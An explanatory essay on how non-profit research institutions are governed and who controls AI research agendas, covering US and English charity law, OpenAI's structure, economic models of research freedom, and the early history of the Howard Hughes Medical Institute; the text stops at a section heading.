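# Non-profit governance of research institutions and who controls the AI research agenda

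## How a research institution without shareholders is run and held to account

A non-profit research institution pays people to do research for a stated purpose, such as curing disease or making artificial intelligence (AI) safe, and has no shareholders. A board of trustees, usually called directors in a US non-profit corporation, runs the institution and is legally responsible for keeping it to that purpose. Private universities, many medical institutes and some AI laboratories are non-profits, while the developers of the most capable AI systems are companies with investors.

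A research institution's agenda is the set of questions it pays people to work on and what it lets them publish. Funders, staff or the owner of the computers may decide that agenda whatever the institution's legal form. People who want AI research to serve the public have often chosen the non-profit form because they expect a laboratory with no owners to enrich to work on different questions from one that has them, but they may be wrong. How much the form can do depends on what it forbids and who can enforce those rules.

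### What a non-profit may do with a surplus

A non-profit may take in more than it spends, but it may not pay the surplus to the people who control it. *Protection and Regulation of Nonprofits and Charitable Assets* (Carlson and Calder, 2018) describes how US states apply this rule, known as the non-distribution constraint. A non-profit corporation cannot issue stock or pay dividends, and it must put its revenue and assets towards its purpose, though it can pay reasonable salaries. To become a tax-exempt charity, it must also apply to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, usually under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts.

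A non-profit laboratory that ends the year with $10 million left over can hire more researchers, buy processors, invest the money for later years or give it to another charity with a similar purpose. It cannot pass the money to its founders, directly or indirectly. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 3-8* (2025), which is not an official statement of the law, lists the usual indirect methods: a salary above what the work is worth, a high rent for a building that a director owns, or a loan to an officer on easy terms. John Marshall Law School lost its tax exemption for the years 1967 to 1973 because the family that ran it had taken interest-free loans and had the school pay for travel, entertainment and health-spa memberships. It qualified again only after unrelated people made up most of the board and trustees could no longer vote on their own pay.

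The penalties fall first on the person who gained. Suppose the laboratory pays its director $1.5 million for work that would cost $1 million elsewhere. On the excess of $500,000 the director owes a tax of 25%, or $125,000, and a further 200%, or $1 million, if he or she does not put matters right in time. A manager who knowingly took part owes 10%, up to $20,000 for each transaction. The IRS can also withdraw the exemption, but in practice it does so only when the organisation no longer works as a charity. (These particular taxes apply to public charities. Private foundations, which typically live on the money of one donor or a few, come under separate and stricter rules.)

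Carlson and Calder concede that "reasonable" pay has no sharp upper limit. It is judged against what similar services cost on the open market, so the constraint leaves room for very large salaries in a field where companies bid heavily for researchers. The constraint stops owners from taking the surplus but does much less to limit how much of it goes to employees.

A second tax rule bars a charity from serving private interests to any substantial degree, even those of outsiders who have no say in running it. In 1989 the US Tax Court refused exemption to a school for political campaign workers because its graduates went to work for one party's candidates, which made the benefit to that party more than incidental. By the same logic, a charitable laboratory whose work mainly served one company would risk losing its exemption. The rule does not govern which of many publicly useful topics the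 laboratory should choose.

### What takes the place of shareholders

Shareholders who dislike how a company is run can vote the directors out or sue them on the company's behalf. They can also sell their shares, which pushes down the price and makes it harder for the company to raise money. If enough of them sell to one bidder, the bidder gains control and can replace the board. A charity has no shares, so it has no share price or takeovers, and most of the pressure on its board has to come from elsewhere.

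A charity is held to account partly through its purposes. In England and Wales these are set out in the "objects clause" of its governing document. *The essential trustee* (2018 version), guidance from the regulator, the Charity Commission, tells trustees to check their plans against that clause rather than a mission statement, which may be worded more loosely. Trustees who spend money on anything else may have to repay it themselves. Most charities need the Commission's permission to change their objects, and they usually cannot replace them altogether. A company is much less constrained, because its shareholders can approve a new line of business whenever they like. But a charity's objects may be broad. A clause such as "to advance research in artificial intelligence for the public benefit" would rule out spending on unrelated activities but would not help anyone choose between work on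 robots and work on making language models honest.

That choice belongs to the board, which owes the charity a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to serve its purpose with care and loyalty. US lawyers commonly divide this duty into three parts. Directors must inform themselves before they decide (care), put the charity's interests ahead of their own (loyalty), and keep to the law and the charity's mission (obedience). Courts apply the business judgment rule, which allows directors to be wrong, for example by backing a dull research programme, if they acted with ordinary prudence and reasonably believed the decision was in the organisation's interest. The English duties are similar in substance.

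The governing document determines who picks the board. Members may elect it, or an outside body such as a local authority may appoint some of the trustees. Where the trustees are the only voting members, they generally fill vacancies themselves, which makes the board hard to capture, since nobody can buy the votes, and just as hard to correct. A trustee appointed by an outside body must still act solely for the charity, so a funder with a seat on the board gains a voice and information but no right to give its appointee orders.

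Shareholders in an ordinary company may mostly vote in their own interest, but English law can hold the members of a charitable company, who have similar votes, to this duty. The UK Supreme Court case *Lehtimäki and others v Cooper* (2020) arose after the founders of a large children's charity separated and the charity planned to grant $360 million to a new charity that one of them had set up. The grant needed the members' approval, and only one member had no conflict of interest. A lower court had already found the grant to be in the charity's best interests. The Supreme Court held that the member owed loyalty to the charity's purposes when he voted, and ordered him to vote in favour.

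In the United States, the state attorney general oversees charities and can investigate them, demand documents and ask a court to remove directors or even dissolve the corporation. Many states also require a charity to notify the attorney general before it merges or sells significant assets. But attorneys general may not substitute their own judgment for the trustees' on matters within the trustees' discretion, such as appointing new trustees or making certain operational decisions, according to a draft by the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges that writes influential summaries of US law, excerpted in The ALI Adviser. An attorney general therefore cannot order a laboratory to drop one line of research for another, though he or she can try to stop it from selling its patents to a director's brother at half price.

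Funders can stop paying without going to court, for any reason or none, and a laboratory that loses its main funder has to cut staff within months. This is the only pressure on a charity's board that can easily influence the choice of research topics.

### Why donors and the public usually cannot sue

A private trust has named beneficiaries, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A charity serves a class of people, such as the sick or the general public, and no single member has a definite claim. English common law therefore let the attorney general represent the public, and US states inherited the arrangement. In the traditional view, donors have no standing, or right to bring a case, because the proper use of a gift is society's concern once they have made it. In a case against Yale University that appears in CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, an heir, a group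 of alumni donors and some students all failed because they lacked standing, even though the attorney general had chosen to stay out.

Supporters of the traditional rule argue that without it, charities would spend their money defending themselves against anyone with a grievance. Critics argue that attorneys general have too few resources to oversee charities well. Goodwin, in *Donor Standing to Enforce Charitable Gifts* (2005), found it virtually impossible for their offices to monitor how each charity uses gifts made for a specific purpose. He counted only thirteen states whose attorney general had a department devoted to charities, though that count is now old. Carlson and Calder, both assistant attorneys general, reported in 2018 that the IRS was examining fewer and fewer exempt organisations even as the number of such organisations grew, so federal oversight had hardly compensated for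 the limits of state oversight.

States have gradually let more people sue over how a charity is run. *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, a 1964 California decision, allowed a minority of a charity's trustees to sue the majority for diverting its assets. Donors have found it harder to gain the right to sue. In 2002, the drafters of a model law on charitable funds considered a clause that would have let large donors enforce the restrictions on their own gifts, but they dropped it. According to *Protecting Donor Intent*, a survey for the Philanthropy Roundtable, which campaigns for donors' rights, only Kansas, Iowa and North Carolina expressly give donors standing by statute, though courts in several other states have let donors sue by treating the gift as a trust or a contract. In *Musk v. Altman* (2026), published by FindLaw, a federal judge in California took a broader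 view of donor standing and let Elon Musk proceed against OpenAI as a past donor. The jury found that he had sued too late and never reached the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

In England and Wales, the *Charities Act 2011* lets the charity, any of its trustees or "any person interested in the charity" bring proceedings. If the charity is local, two or more inhabitants of the area may also do so. All of them first need permission from the Charity Commission or, if it refuses, from a High Court judge. The Commission can go to court itself, with the attorney general's agreement.

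Employees of a research institution who believe that the board has abandoned its purpose can complain to the regulator, talk to the press or resign, but in most places they cannot take the board to court over it. A single dissenting trustee often can, so who sits on the board matters more than how discontented the staff or the public are.

### Control without ownership of the profits

An ordinary share carries a control right and an economic right. The control right is the power to appoint and remove the board and to approve or block major decisions. The economic right is a claim to profits or to the value of the share. Lawyers can separate the two, which is how a non-profit can run a company that has outside investors. Eldar and Ørberg, in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026), give the example of the clothing firm Patagonia. A tax-exempt non-profit receives the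 cash, while a separate purpose trust manages the company and keeps its production in line with environmental aims.

Eldar and Ørberg distinguish two reasons for a non-profit to control a company. At Novo Nordisk, Ikea and Rolex, a foundation controls a business that pursues profit much as its competitors do, and the foundation spends its income on charity. In other cases the non-profit wants the company itself to behave differently, for instance to develop a technology responsibly when caution costs money. This second arrangement is fragile because outside investors have every reason to press for profit. Eldar and Ørberg argue that US law addresses the wrong danger. It taxes private foundations at up to 200% if they keep more than 20% of a business past the deadline for selling the excess, yet it lets other non-profits control companies with few safeguards against investors' influence.

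The percentage of shares an owner holds is a poor measure of its control. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, holds about 26% of the OpenAI company's stock but appoints all of its directors. The management scholar Alnoor Ebrahim concludes from the 26% that the foundation has given up nearly three quarters of its control (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). This confuses economic rights with control rights. A board with formal power may still not use it against the investors who finance the company.

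Several AI developers are public benefit corporations (PBCs), companies with shareholders that can pay dividends but whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. A PBC is not a non-profit, and the IRS does not treat the form as tax-exempt. The duty to balance is the form's weak point. The board decides how much weight each side gets, and Delaware, where many US companies incorporate, lets it choose profit over purpose even if a non-profit picked the directors, according to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI must remain accountable to the public and its charitable purpose*. PBC status mostly protects a board that wants to forgo revenue for its purpose, and does little to constrain a board that does not.

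### Four levers on a research agenda

Day to day, the research agenda depends less on who appoints the trustees than on who controls the budget, hiring, computing power and permission to publish. The budget determines which projects exist. Hiring matters because scientists with long contracts bring their own research questions. In AI, a team also needs computing power to train a large model or test an idea at scale. Decisions about publication determine what the rest of the world learns from the work. The people who usually hold these powers differ by type of institution, roughly as follows.

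| Lever | Company | University | Non-profit laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Executives, under a board that shareholders elect | Outside funders, through grants that professors apply for; the university for the rest | The board, except where a funder has tied the money to a project |
| Hiring | Managers | Departments, for posts; professors, for their own teams | The director and senior scientists |
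| Computing power | Executives, or a larger partner that supplies it | Those who run university and national facilities; cloud companies that donate time | The board if it can afford to buy; otherwise the supplier or donor |
| Permission to publish | Managers and company lawyers | The researcher, unless a sponsor's contract limits it | The director, under the board's policy and any contract with a funder or partner |

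A contract can shift control of any of these four levers without changing the board or the stated purpose. In 2019, according to the court's order in *Musk v. Altman*, Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing and took an exclusive one-year licence to sell one of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI could not release openly during that year. This gave Microsoft at least partial control of two of the levers. Non-profits probably find computing power the hardest to keep control of, because they cannot sell shares to pay for it.

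How much of the budget a board controls depends on the terms of the funding. Core funding supports an institution's general work, and the board decides how to allocate it. A restricted grant funds a named project, and the recipient may not spend it on anything else. If a laboratory has $10 million left over, but $8 million of that is the unspent part of a grant for a medical imaging study, its trustees can reallocate only $2 million, and they may also have to pay the rent from that amount.

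The restriction is legally binding. The Charity Commission lists compliance with it among trustees' duties, and nearly every US state has adopted some version of the model law on charitable funds. Under that law, a charity that wants to lift a restriction on an endowment must normally ask a court. In the standard version, it may act alone only if the fund is worth less than $25,000 and is more than twenty years old, and it must still notify the attorney general, though not the donor. Goodwin found that, in practice, charities often spend restricted gifts on their general operations.

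That risk is greatest for donors who gave everything at once or who have died. A foundation or ministry that pays in yearly instalments can ask for reports and hold back the next payment, so it has little need to go to court. Funders who provide core funding have the same power. If all of an institution's core funding comes from one source, its trustees may choose this year's projects freely, but they know that the same funder will decide on next year's money.

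## Four predictions about ownership and research

Economists, lawyers and organisation theorists have made four predictions about institutions without owners. The first is that they do different research from institutions with owners. The second is that they have nobody to insist on good work, and the third is that their staff gain control. The fourth is that a funder who can cut off next year's money may matter more than an institution's legal form. All four predate today's AI laboratories, so nobody devised them to fit those laboratories.

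### Prediction 1: ownership matters

On this view, a non-profit does research that a company with the same money and people would not do, and it cuts fewer corners where outsiders cannot check.

The argument began with Richard Nelson's "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" (1959) and Kenneth Arrow's "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962). Both economists worked at the RAND Corporation, itself a non-profit. Arrow gave three reasons why companies do too little research. First, research is risky, and nobody can sell full insurance against failure, because an insured inventor has less reason to succeed. Second, research produces information, which the inventor can only partly keep to himself. Third, information costs almost nothing to reuse, so charging for it excludes people who could have used it for free.

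Arrow's example is a metal that turns out to resist high heat. To collect the full value of the discovery, the discoverer would have to charge everyone who uses the metal for that property, everyone who tests related metals because of the discovery, and everyone who benefits from those tests. No patent law could make this possible. Selling the information directly is awkward too, because a buyer cannot judge its worth until he has it, and by then he has no need to pay. The problem is worst for basic research, because its results serve mainly as a starting point for more research.

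Arrow concluded that a government or some other body not governed by profit and loss would have to finance research. His argument doesn't settle who should own research institutions, because a company could do the work with a government grant. Nelson had given a reason for ownership to matter in 1959. As Nelson (2006) recalled in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, he preferred universities to company laboratories for publicly funded work because both the motives of academics and the mission of universities encouraged open publication.

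Nelson also admitted that he had been wrong to assume that nobody could patent basic scientific findings. In 1980 the Bayh-Dole Act let US universities patent the results of publicly funded research, and he says they took it as a mandate to make money. He describes a patent on a way of recognising stem cells, based on a Johns Hopkins oncologist's research. One company received an exclusive licence. A rival developed a workable method first, but it lost the resulting lawsuit and in effect closed down. Universities patent research even though they have no shareholders, so a lack of owners does not by itself keep research open.

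The other half of prediction 1 concerns trust. In "The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise" (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that non-profits arise where buyers or donors cannot tell what they are getting, which he called contract failure. For example, someone who pays a relief agency to feed people abroad never sees the food arrive. An owner entitled to the profits could keep the money, and the non-distribution constraint removes much of the temptation to do so. A laboratory's report that its own system is safe raises the same difficulty, because readers can seldom tell how hard the laboratory looked for problems.

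Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, turned this into a model. A founder collects payment for something and only then chooses its quality, q, which costs c(q) to provide. The customer cannot prove poor quality in court, but each unit of quality the founder cuts costs him b in reputation or conscience. In a company he keeps every dollar he saves, so he cuts until the last unit of quality costs exactly b to provide:

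c′(q) = b

In a non-profit he can spend the saving only on perquisites, such as a better office or a shorter working day. A dollar of these is worth only d to him, where d is less than one, so he stops cutting earlier:

d × c′(q) = b

Suppose quality costs q²/2, b is 10 and a dollar of perquisites is worth 50 cents. The company then provides 10 units of quality and the non-profit 20. Even a purely self-interested founder may choose the non-profit form, because customers who expect better quality will pay more.

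In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the non-profit form loses its appeal as profits rise, because there is a limit to how much a founder can enjoy perks such as office furniture. They therefore expect very profitable firms to be companies. The commitment also fails if the founder can convert the non-profit into a company after collecting the money. For a laboratory whose research may become valuable, the pressure to abandon the form should be greatest when it has profits to distribute.

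*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, rejects this whole line of reasoning. It finds that non-profits are not generally more trustworthy, and that it is a mistake to compare what non-profit and for-profit managers would gain from cheating. The objection has some force, since a manager who gains half as much from cheating may still gain enough to do it. Non-profit managers also have a weaker incentive to make savings of any kind, so a non-profit that is slow to skimp on quality will be equally slow to stop wasting money.

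### Prediction 2: money decides, whatever the legal form

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik's theory of resource dependence, set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), holds that organisations respond to whoever supplies the resources they need to survive. How far they respond depends on how badly they need the resource, how much discretion the supplier has over it, and whether they could get it elsewhere, with no separate factor for whether they have shareholders.

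If a laboratory spends $50 million a year and twenty foundations each give $2.5 million, its director can refuse any one of them, but could not refuse a single donor who gives $40 million. A smaller contribution might also give a donor great influence if it is hard to replace. For example, donated computing time might be worth only a tenth of the budget, but no other supplier may have enough processors to spare.

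Pfeffer and Salancik thought organisations could manage their dependence on others by finding more funders, building up reserves or putting an important supplier on the board to win its commitment. Their theory therefore predicts that a laboratory's freedom varies with its reserves and the number of its funders, and that its legal form has little further effect. A company laboratory with a rich and patient parent should behave much like an endowed institute.

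Some of the history fits. Nelson describes how William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley went back to the theory of semiconductors to find out why, and the work led to a Nobel Prize. The telephone company that owned Bell Laboratories had shareholders, but it also had a regulated monopoly and a steady income. Arrow's theory allows for such cases, because a large corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurance company. One famous laboratory is weak evidence for a general rule, but it shows that a company with shareholders can do basic research.

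Glaeser and Shleifer give a reason, missing from Pfeffer and Salancik's account, why donors might have more power over a non-profit than over a company. An unrestricted gift to a company makes the owner richer but doesn't change the owner's choice of quality. In a non-profit, extra money makes further perquisites less attractive, so quality rises. The effect fades as the institution grows rich, and in the model donations fall by one dollar for every extra dollar of other income.

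They suggest this may explain why some well-endowed institutions work hard to stay short of cash, for example by limiting their spending to 5% of the endowment each year. If so, an institution's dependence on its funders is partly its own doing, because a board that could live off its reserves may prefer to keep raising money.

### Prediction 3: without owners, accountability is weak

In "Separation of Ownership and Control" (1983), Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen distinguished between proposing and carrying out projects, and approving them and monitoring the results. They argued that when managers risk other people's money, an organisation survives only if it keeps these two roles apart. In a company, the board approves and monitors, and shareholders and the threat of a takeover keep the board alert.

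A non-profit has no residual claimants, people entitled to whatever remains after it has paid its bills. Fama and Jensen saw this as an advantage with donors, who know that no owner can lawfully take their gift as profit. But managers can still waste the gift. Fama and Jensen thought that large donors on the board guard against this, because they want the institution to use their money well. Glaeser and Shleifer also regard donors as perhaps the ideal board members, since they have an interest in limiting perks.

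By this reasoning, accountability should be weakest where no living donor is paying attention, as when an institution is funded by the endowment of a founder who has died. Predictions 2 and 3 therefore describe different effects of the same endowment. Resource dependence implies that an endowed institute can take on long and unfashionable projects, but by Fama and Jensen's argument nobody will make it stop the ones that fail.

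The legal scholar Evelyn Brody doubted that anyone could fully take the owners' place in a non-profit. In agency theory, an agent such as a manager acts on behalf of a principal such as a shareholder. The title of Brody's article, "Agents Without Principals" (1996), refers to charities, which have managers but no equivalent of shareholders, and whose donors and beneficiaries can seldom go to court. Yet Brody also argued that non-profits and companies were becoming more alike in economic terms. The managers of a large company with thousands of scattered shareholders are also hard to supervise, so the gap in accountability between non-profits and companies may be narrower than a comparison with an owner-run firm suggests.

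Any such gap is hard to see in research because, as Arrow pointed out, nobody can reliably predict the results from the inputs. Ten years without results may reflect idleness or bad luck. Funders commonly pay for costs rather than results, because payment by results would put too much risk on the researcher. The remaining discipline comes largely from renewal, since past performance affects who gets the next contract. An institute with a permanent endowment escapes this discipline because it never has to apply for a contract.

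### Prediction 4: staff take control when owners are absent

Glaeser, who edited *The Governance of Not-for-Profit Organizations* (2003), argued that the elite staff benefit from weak accountability at non-profits. They know the work better than the board does, they are there every day, and they have careers at stake. Over time a non-profit hospital comes to serve its doctors, a university its professors and a museum its curators. Mark Pauly and Michael Redisch had already described the non-profit hospital as a physicians' cooperative in 1973.

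For a research scientist, the most valuable benefit of the job is often the choice of topic. A surplus that the institution cannot pay out may go into equipment, assistants and time for the projects that senior researchers like best. Under staff control, the agenda follows the researchers' interests where these differ from the institution's stated purpose. The results may still be excellent, which distinguishes Glaeser's prediction from prediction 3.

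Staff may also have been promised influence when they joined. Glaeser and Shleifer treat the non-profit form partly as protection for employees. If an owner could profit from cutting pay, professors who had spent years building skills useful only at their own university would be easy to exploit, and they might never have built those skills. On this account, staff influence is part of the terms that attracted good people.

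Staff at non-profit laboratories may be powerful because their skills are scarce. Researchers who are hard to replace can threaten to leave together, and the threat works on a company as well as on a charity. If scientists in shareholder-owned laboratories have just as much say over their topics, the labour market is a more likely cause of that power than the absence of owners.

### When free researchers do better than directed ones

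Whether staff control is good for research depends largely on how far the research is from a usable result. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) work out the condition in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*. They compare academia, where researchers choose their own approach, with companies, where a manager can tell them what to do.

In their model a line of research has several stages, and it yields a product worth V only if every stage succeeds. In the simplest version one researcher works on each stage. Each stage has a practical approach, which succeeds with probability p, and an alternative approach, which never moves the line forward. The researcher will prefer the practical approach with probability α, but nobody knows which approach the researcher will prefer until he or she has studied the problem. Having to follow the other approach is as bad for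 the researcher as losing a sum z. The researcher could earn R outside research.

Free researchers always do what they prefer, so they accept a wage of R. Directed researchers always follow the practical approach and know that they will dislike it with probability 1 − α, so they ask for R + (1 − α)z. Write Π for the value of completing the present stage, which at the last stage is simply V. The expected payoffs are:

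Directed: pΠ − R − (1 − α)z

Free: αpΠ − R

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (1 − α)(pΠ − z). Free researchers therefore do better whenever

pΠ < z

The condition does not depend on the probability α because direction changes what happens only when the researcher would otherwise have worked on something else. In those cases, direction adds pΠ, the expected value of the stage, and costs z, the compensation for lost freedom.

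Π rises as the line advances because fewer stages remain that could fail. Once directing researchers becomes worthwhile, it remains so at every later stage, so in this model it is always best to leave researchers free at first and direct them later. A stage with free researchers must still be worth its cost, which requires αpΠ to exceed R. Both conditions can hold only if αz exceeds R.

Suppose R is $100,000, α is three-quarters and z is $400,000. A directed researcher then costs $200,000. Aghion and colleagues use the same two salaries, $100,000 and $200,000, in their opening illustration. Suppose also that each of four stages has an even chance of success and that the final product is worth $5.6 million. The calculation works backward from the last stage, and the higher of the two payoffs at each stage becomes the value of completing the stage before it.

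| Stage | Value of success (Π) | Expected gain (pΠ) | Payoff if directed | Payoff if free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (last) | $5,600,000 | $2,800,000 | $2,600,000 | $2,000,000 |
| 3 | $2,600,000 | $1,300,000 | $1,100,000 | $875,000 |
| 2 | $1,100,000 | $550,000 | $350,000 | $312,500 |
| 1 (first) | $350,000 | $175,000 | −$25,000 | $31,250 |

At the last stage, the expected gain of $2.8 million far exceeds the $400,000 that freedom is worth to the researcher, and directing the research is better by $600,000. At the first stage, the expected gain is only $175,000. Free researchers would start the line of research, but a company would not, because it would lose money at the first stage even though the three later stages are profitable.

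If the product were worth $7.6 million, a company could make $100,000 by taking on the first stage, while free researchers would produce $125,000. Aghion and colleagues worry that in this middle range, an idea passes into private hands too soon because a company finds it just profitable enough. If the product were worth more than $9.2 million, directing the researchers from the start would be better.

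The result is sensitive to how much more companies pay. Aghion and colleagues cite Scott Stern's study of biologists with several job offers, which found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid roughly 20–30% less. If companies pay 25% more instead of 100% more, αz exceeds R only if α is above 0.8, which means researchers would have to pick the practical approach, unprompted, more than four times in five.

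The paper's opening example also leaves little margin. In it, a drug project has ten stages, and success at the first is worth about $10 million. The paper suggests that academia may well be the better place for the project because each scientist costs $100,000 less there. If the first stage has a one-in-ten chance of success, academia is better only if scientists who are free to choose their own work stray from the project less than one time in ten.

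Aghion and colleagues reply that such pay gaps understate the value of freedom. Some scientists would not work for a company at any salary, so they are missing from comparisons of people who consider both kinds of offer, and a company must also pay supervisors to direct the research. Both points are fair, but neither shows how large the understatement is. A bidding war for researchers makes things harder for a non-profit because it raises the outside wage R for everyone, while the value people place on freedom may not rise with it.

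Two extensions strengthen the case for freedom. In one, several researchers can work on a stage independently, so cheaper researchers mean more attempts. The paper gives an example of an eight-stage line of research in which academics cost nothing and each attempt at a stage has a one-in-ten chance of success. The whole line succeeds 7.8% of the time if the first three stages stay in academia, but 4.4% of the time if a company takes over after the first, because the company hires only about two people for the second stage. Much of this difference depends on the assumption that academics cost nothing.

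The other extension drops the assumption that the alternative approach is worthless. With some probability, the approach starts new lines of research, which add their expected value to z on the right-hand side of the condition. This makes freedom worth keeping for longer. A company would direct its researchers away from these lines because they are too far from a product to be profitable at company salaries.

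Ownership matters because companies have difficulty keeping a promise of research freedom. Google and 3M have let some staff spend a day a week on their own projects, but managers can still withdraw that freedom, for instance by buying equipment that suits only the practical approach. In one version of the model, managers must make an effort to find out which approach is practical. The effort is worth more as the payoff gets closer, so companies tighten control as projects mature. University administrators whose pay does not depend on profit have no reason to make the effort, so researchers stay free.

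The administrators' indifference protects the researchers, and a charter alone does not guarantee that indifference. A non-profit director who cares deeply about the mission has a strong reason to learn which approach is practical and insist on it. A funder can do the same through a restricted grant. In the model, institutions without owners do different early-stage research because their staff choose it, so the model supports prediction 1 by way of prediction 4.

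### What would count for or against each prediction

Simply comparing non-profits with companies cannot show whether ownership affects research. Glaeser and Shleifer's model implies that founders who care more about quality tend to choose the non-profit form, so a difference in research may come from the founders. A change in one thing at a single laboratory, while the rest stays the same, is better evidence.

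| Prediction | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ownership matters | A laboratory changes its legal form but keeps its funders and staff, and its topics or publication policy change | Companies and non-profits with similar money and staff study the same questions and publish as freely |
| 2. Money decides | The agenda shifts when a large funder arrives, leaves or changes its mind, under the same board and form | A board refuses its main funder, keeps to its agenda and survives |
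| 3. Weak accountability | Failing programmes run for years and nobody replaces the director, above all where no living donor is watching | A board closes weak programmes or removes leaders without pressure from a funder or a court |
| 4. Staff take control | Topics follow the interests of senior researchers, and a board that tries to change course gives way | A board redirects the work over the staff's objections, or staff have equal power in companies |

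In *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and colleagues tested the model of free and directed researchers on research into the genetics of laboratory mice. They expected private researchers to concentrate on late-stage projects that end in patents.

Some observations fit several predictions at once. For example, an endowed institute might do unusual basic research because of its organizational form, its money or its staff. Checking whether anyone outside the research group can stop a project, and whether anyone ever has, helps distinguish these explanations.

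When a non-profit becomes a company once its research is lucrative, the evidence is mixed. The conversion counts against prediction 1 because the non-profit form did not last. But it is also evidence that the non-profit rule had started to constrain the organization, which would otherwise have had little reason to escape it.

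## The Howard Hughes Medical Institute: a charity that owned an aircraft company

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) is a US non-profit that employs biologists and medical scientists at universities across the country. It has had the same legal form since 1953, but for two decades it spent very little on research. By 1987 it was spending about $200 million a year. Its trustees, assets and tax position all changed in between, so its history is a fair test of what effect the non-profit form has by itself.

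### One trustee and an aircraft company

Howard Hughes was an aviator, film producer and industrialist who owned the Hughes Tool Company outright. In December 1953 he moved its electronics division into a new firm, Hughes Aircraft, and gave all the shares to a new Delaware charity for medical research and education. The charter gave the charity a single trustee, and Hughes took the post. After he died, Chancellor Brown had to decide who controlled the charity, and the judgment in *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1984) is the fullest account of these arrangements.

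Accounts of why Hughes founded the charity differ. HHMI traces the idea to a plane crash he survived in the 1940s, according to McCook in *Left Out*, while the biographer Richard Hack points to a threat from the Secretary of the Air Force to cancel the company's contracts. The journalist Brinkley tells the second story in detail in *The Richest*, a 1986 article. Hughes would neither make decisions nor let his executives make them, and his senior staff were threatening to resign. The Secretary gave him 90 days to sort the company out, and he filed the papers for the charity on the last day. Hughes did have some earlier interest in research. He paid the salaries of six physician-scientists from 1951, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Howard Hughes Medical Institute*. But the timing and the choice of asset fit the quarrel with the Air Force better.

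On paper, the charter fully met the non-distribution constraint. It barred dividends, loans and gifts to the trustee, and required the institute's assets to go to similar charities if it closed. In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, an earlier ruling in the same dispute, Chancellor Marvel (1979) noted that Hughes therefore had no financial interest in the institute. Hughes kept all the control rights in Hughes Aircraft even though he had given up the economic rights.

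By Brinkley's account, the institute started with no direct endowment and a debt of $18 million. For its first ten years, most of what it received from Hughes Aircraft went back to Hughes Tool, which Hughes owned, through leases and debt repayments. The institute spent less than $45,000 on research in its first full year and less than $5 million in its first ten. Hughes also tried and failed to make the charity cover Hughes Tool's losses. In 1968 he schemed to offer to move the institute to Las Vegas if the government stopped testing nuclear weapons in Nevada.

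Hardly anyone oversaw the institute. Brown found only one entry in its minute book between 1953 and 1968, and it was inconsequential. The Medical Advisory Board, a group of doctors, did the actual work, and George Thorn of Harvard ran the research side part-time. They gave small sums to a few dozen investigators whom colleagues and friends had recommended.

In 1955 the IRS refused the institute a tax exemption because it considered the institute a device for siphoning off taxable income. The agency reversed its decision in March 1957, within three months of a $205,000 loan from Hughes to the brother of Vice President Richard Nixon. The timing became an issue in the 1960 presidential election, but the government took no action against Hughes. From 1962 the Texas congressman Wright Patman attacked HHMI as a charity whose real business was running an aircraft company. CAFE's *An Imposition on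 the Kindhearted American People*, a short history of that campaign, credits Patman with securing rules in the Tax Reform Act of 1969 that made foundations pay out a minimum each year.

HHMI was exempt from the private foundation rules because the IRS classed it as a medical research organisation, a charity that does its own research in conjunction with hospitals. That status let it keep all of Hughes Aircraft, whereas a private foundation would have had to sell most of the shares.

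### How a court came to choose the trustees

Hughes died in April 1976 without naming a successor. Whoever controlled the institute would also control a defence company that by 1982 had 64,300 employees and sales of $4.4 billion. In 1978 Delaware's attorney general and William Lummis, Hughes's cousin and an administrator of his estate, asked the Court of Chancery to appoint a new trustee. The institute's Executive Committee, a small group that Hughes had used to manage it, responded by rewriting the charter to abolish the post of trustee and give the trustee's powers to the committee.

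Marvel removed Lummis from the case in 1979. Hughes had not owned any part of the charity, so his estate inherited no stake in it, and Delaware followed the traditional rule that only the attorney general could sue. The non-profit form had done little for medical research while Hughes was alive, but after his death it kept the aircraft company's shares committed to that purpose. Otherwise, the company would have gone to his heirs with the rest of his fortune.

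The trial before Brown depended on a twenty-word sentence in the institute's bylaws, which gave the committee the trustee's powers if there was no trustee. Hughes had lived in seclusion and dealt with his lawyers through aides, mostly by spoken message, so nobody could show that he had approved the sentence. The attorney general showed that Hughes had signed the resolution adopting the bylaws about two weeks before his lawyer drafted the sentence. Hughes had also been furious about a similar clause in 1970 and had forced out the man who wrote it. Brown concluded that Hughes had probably never agreed to the new one.

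The committee also argued that its members, as the only managers left, had inherited the power to change the charter. Brown rejected this because it would mean that an agent becomes the principal when the principal dies. He treated the committee as caretakers who could look after the assets but not appoint themselves. That left the court to choose, and Brown made clear that he disliked the task.

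According to a memo to HHMI's scientists from their research director (Cahill, 1985), the court accepted four trustees the institute had nominated and four from the other side, and those eight elected a retired chairman of the bank Morgan Stanley as the ninth. HHMI calls the eight its Charter Trustees and says they held office for life. Lummis, whom the court had barred from suing, was one of them and served until 2007.

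Both surviving members of the old Executive Committee joined the new board, and one of them, Thorn, became its chairman. The new president, Donald Fredrickson, was a former director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funds most US medical research. He had already been advising HHMI for about a year at the request of a committee member.

### Research spending before and after

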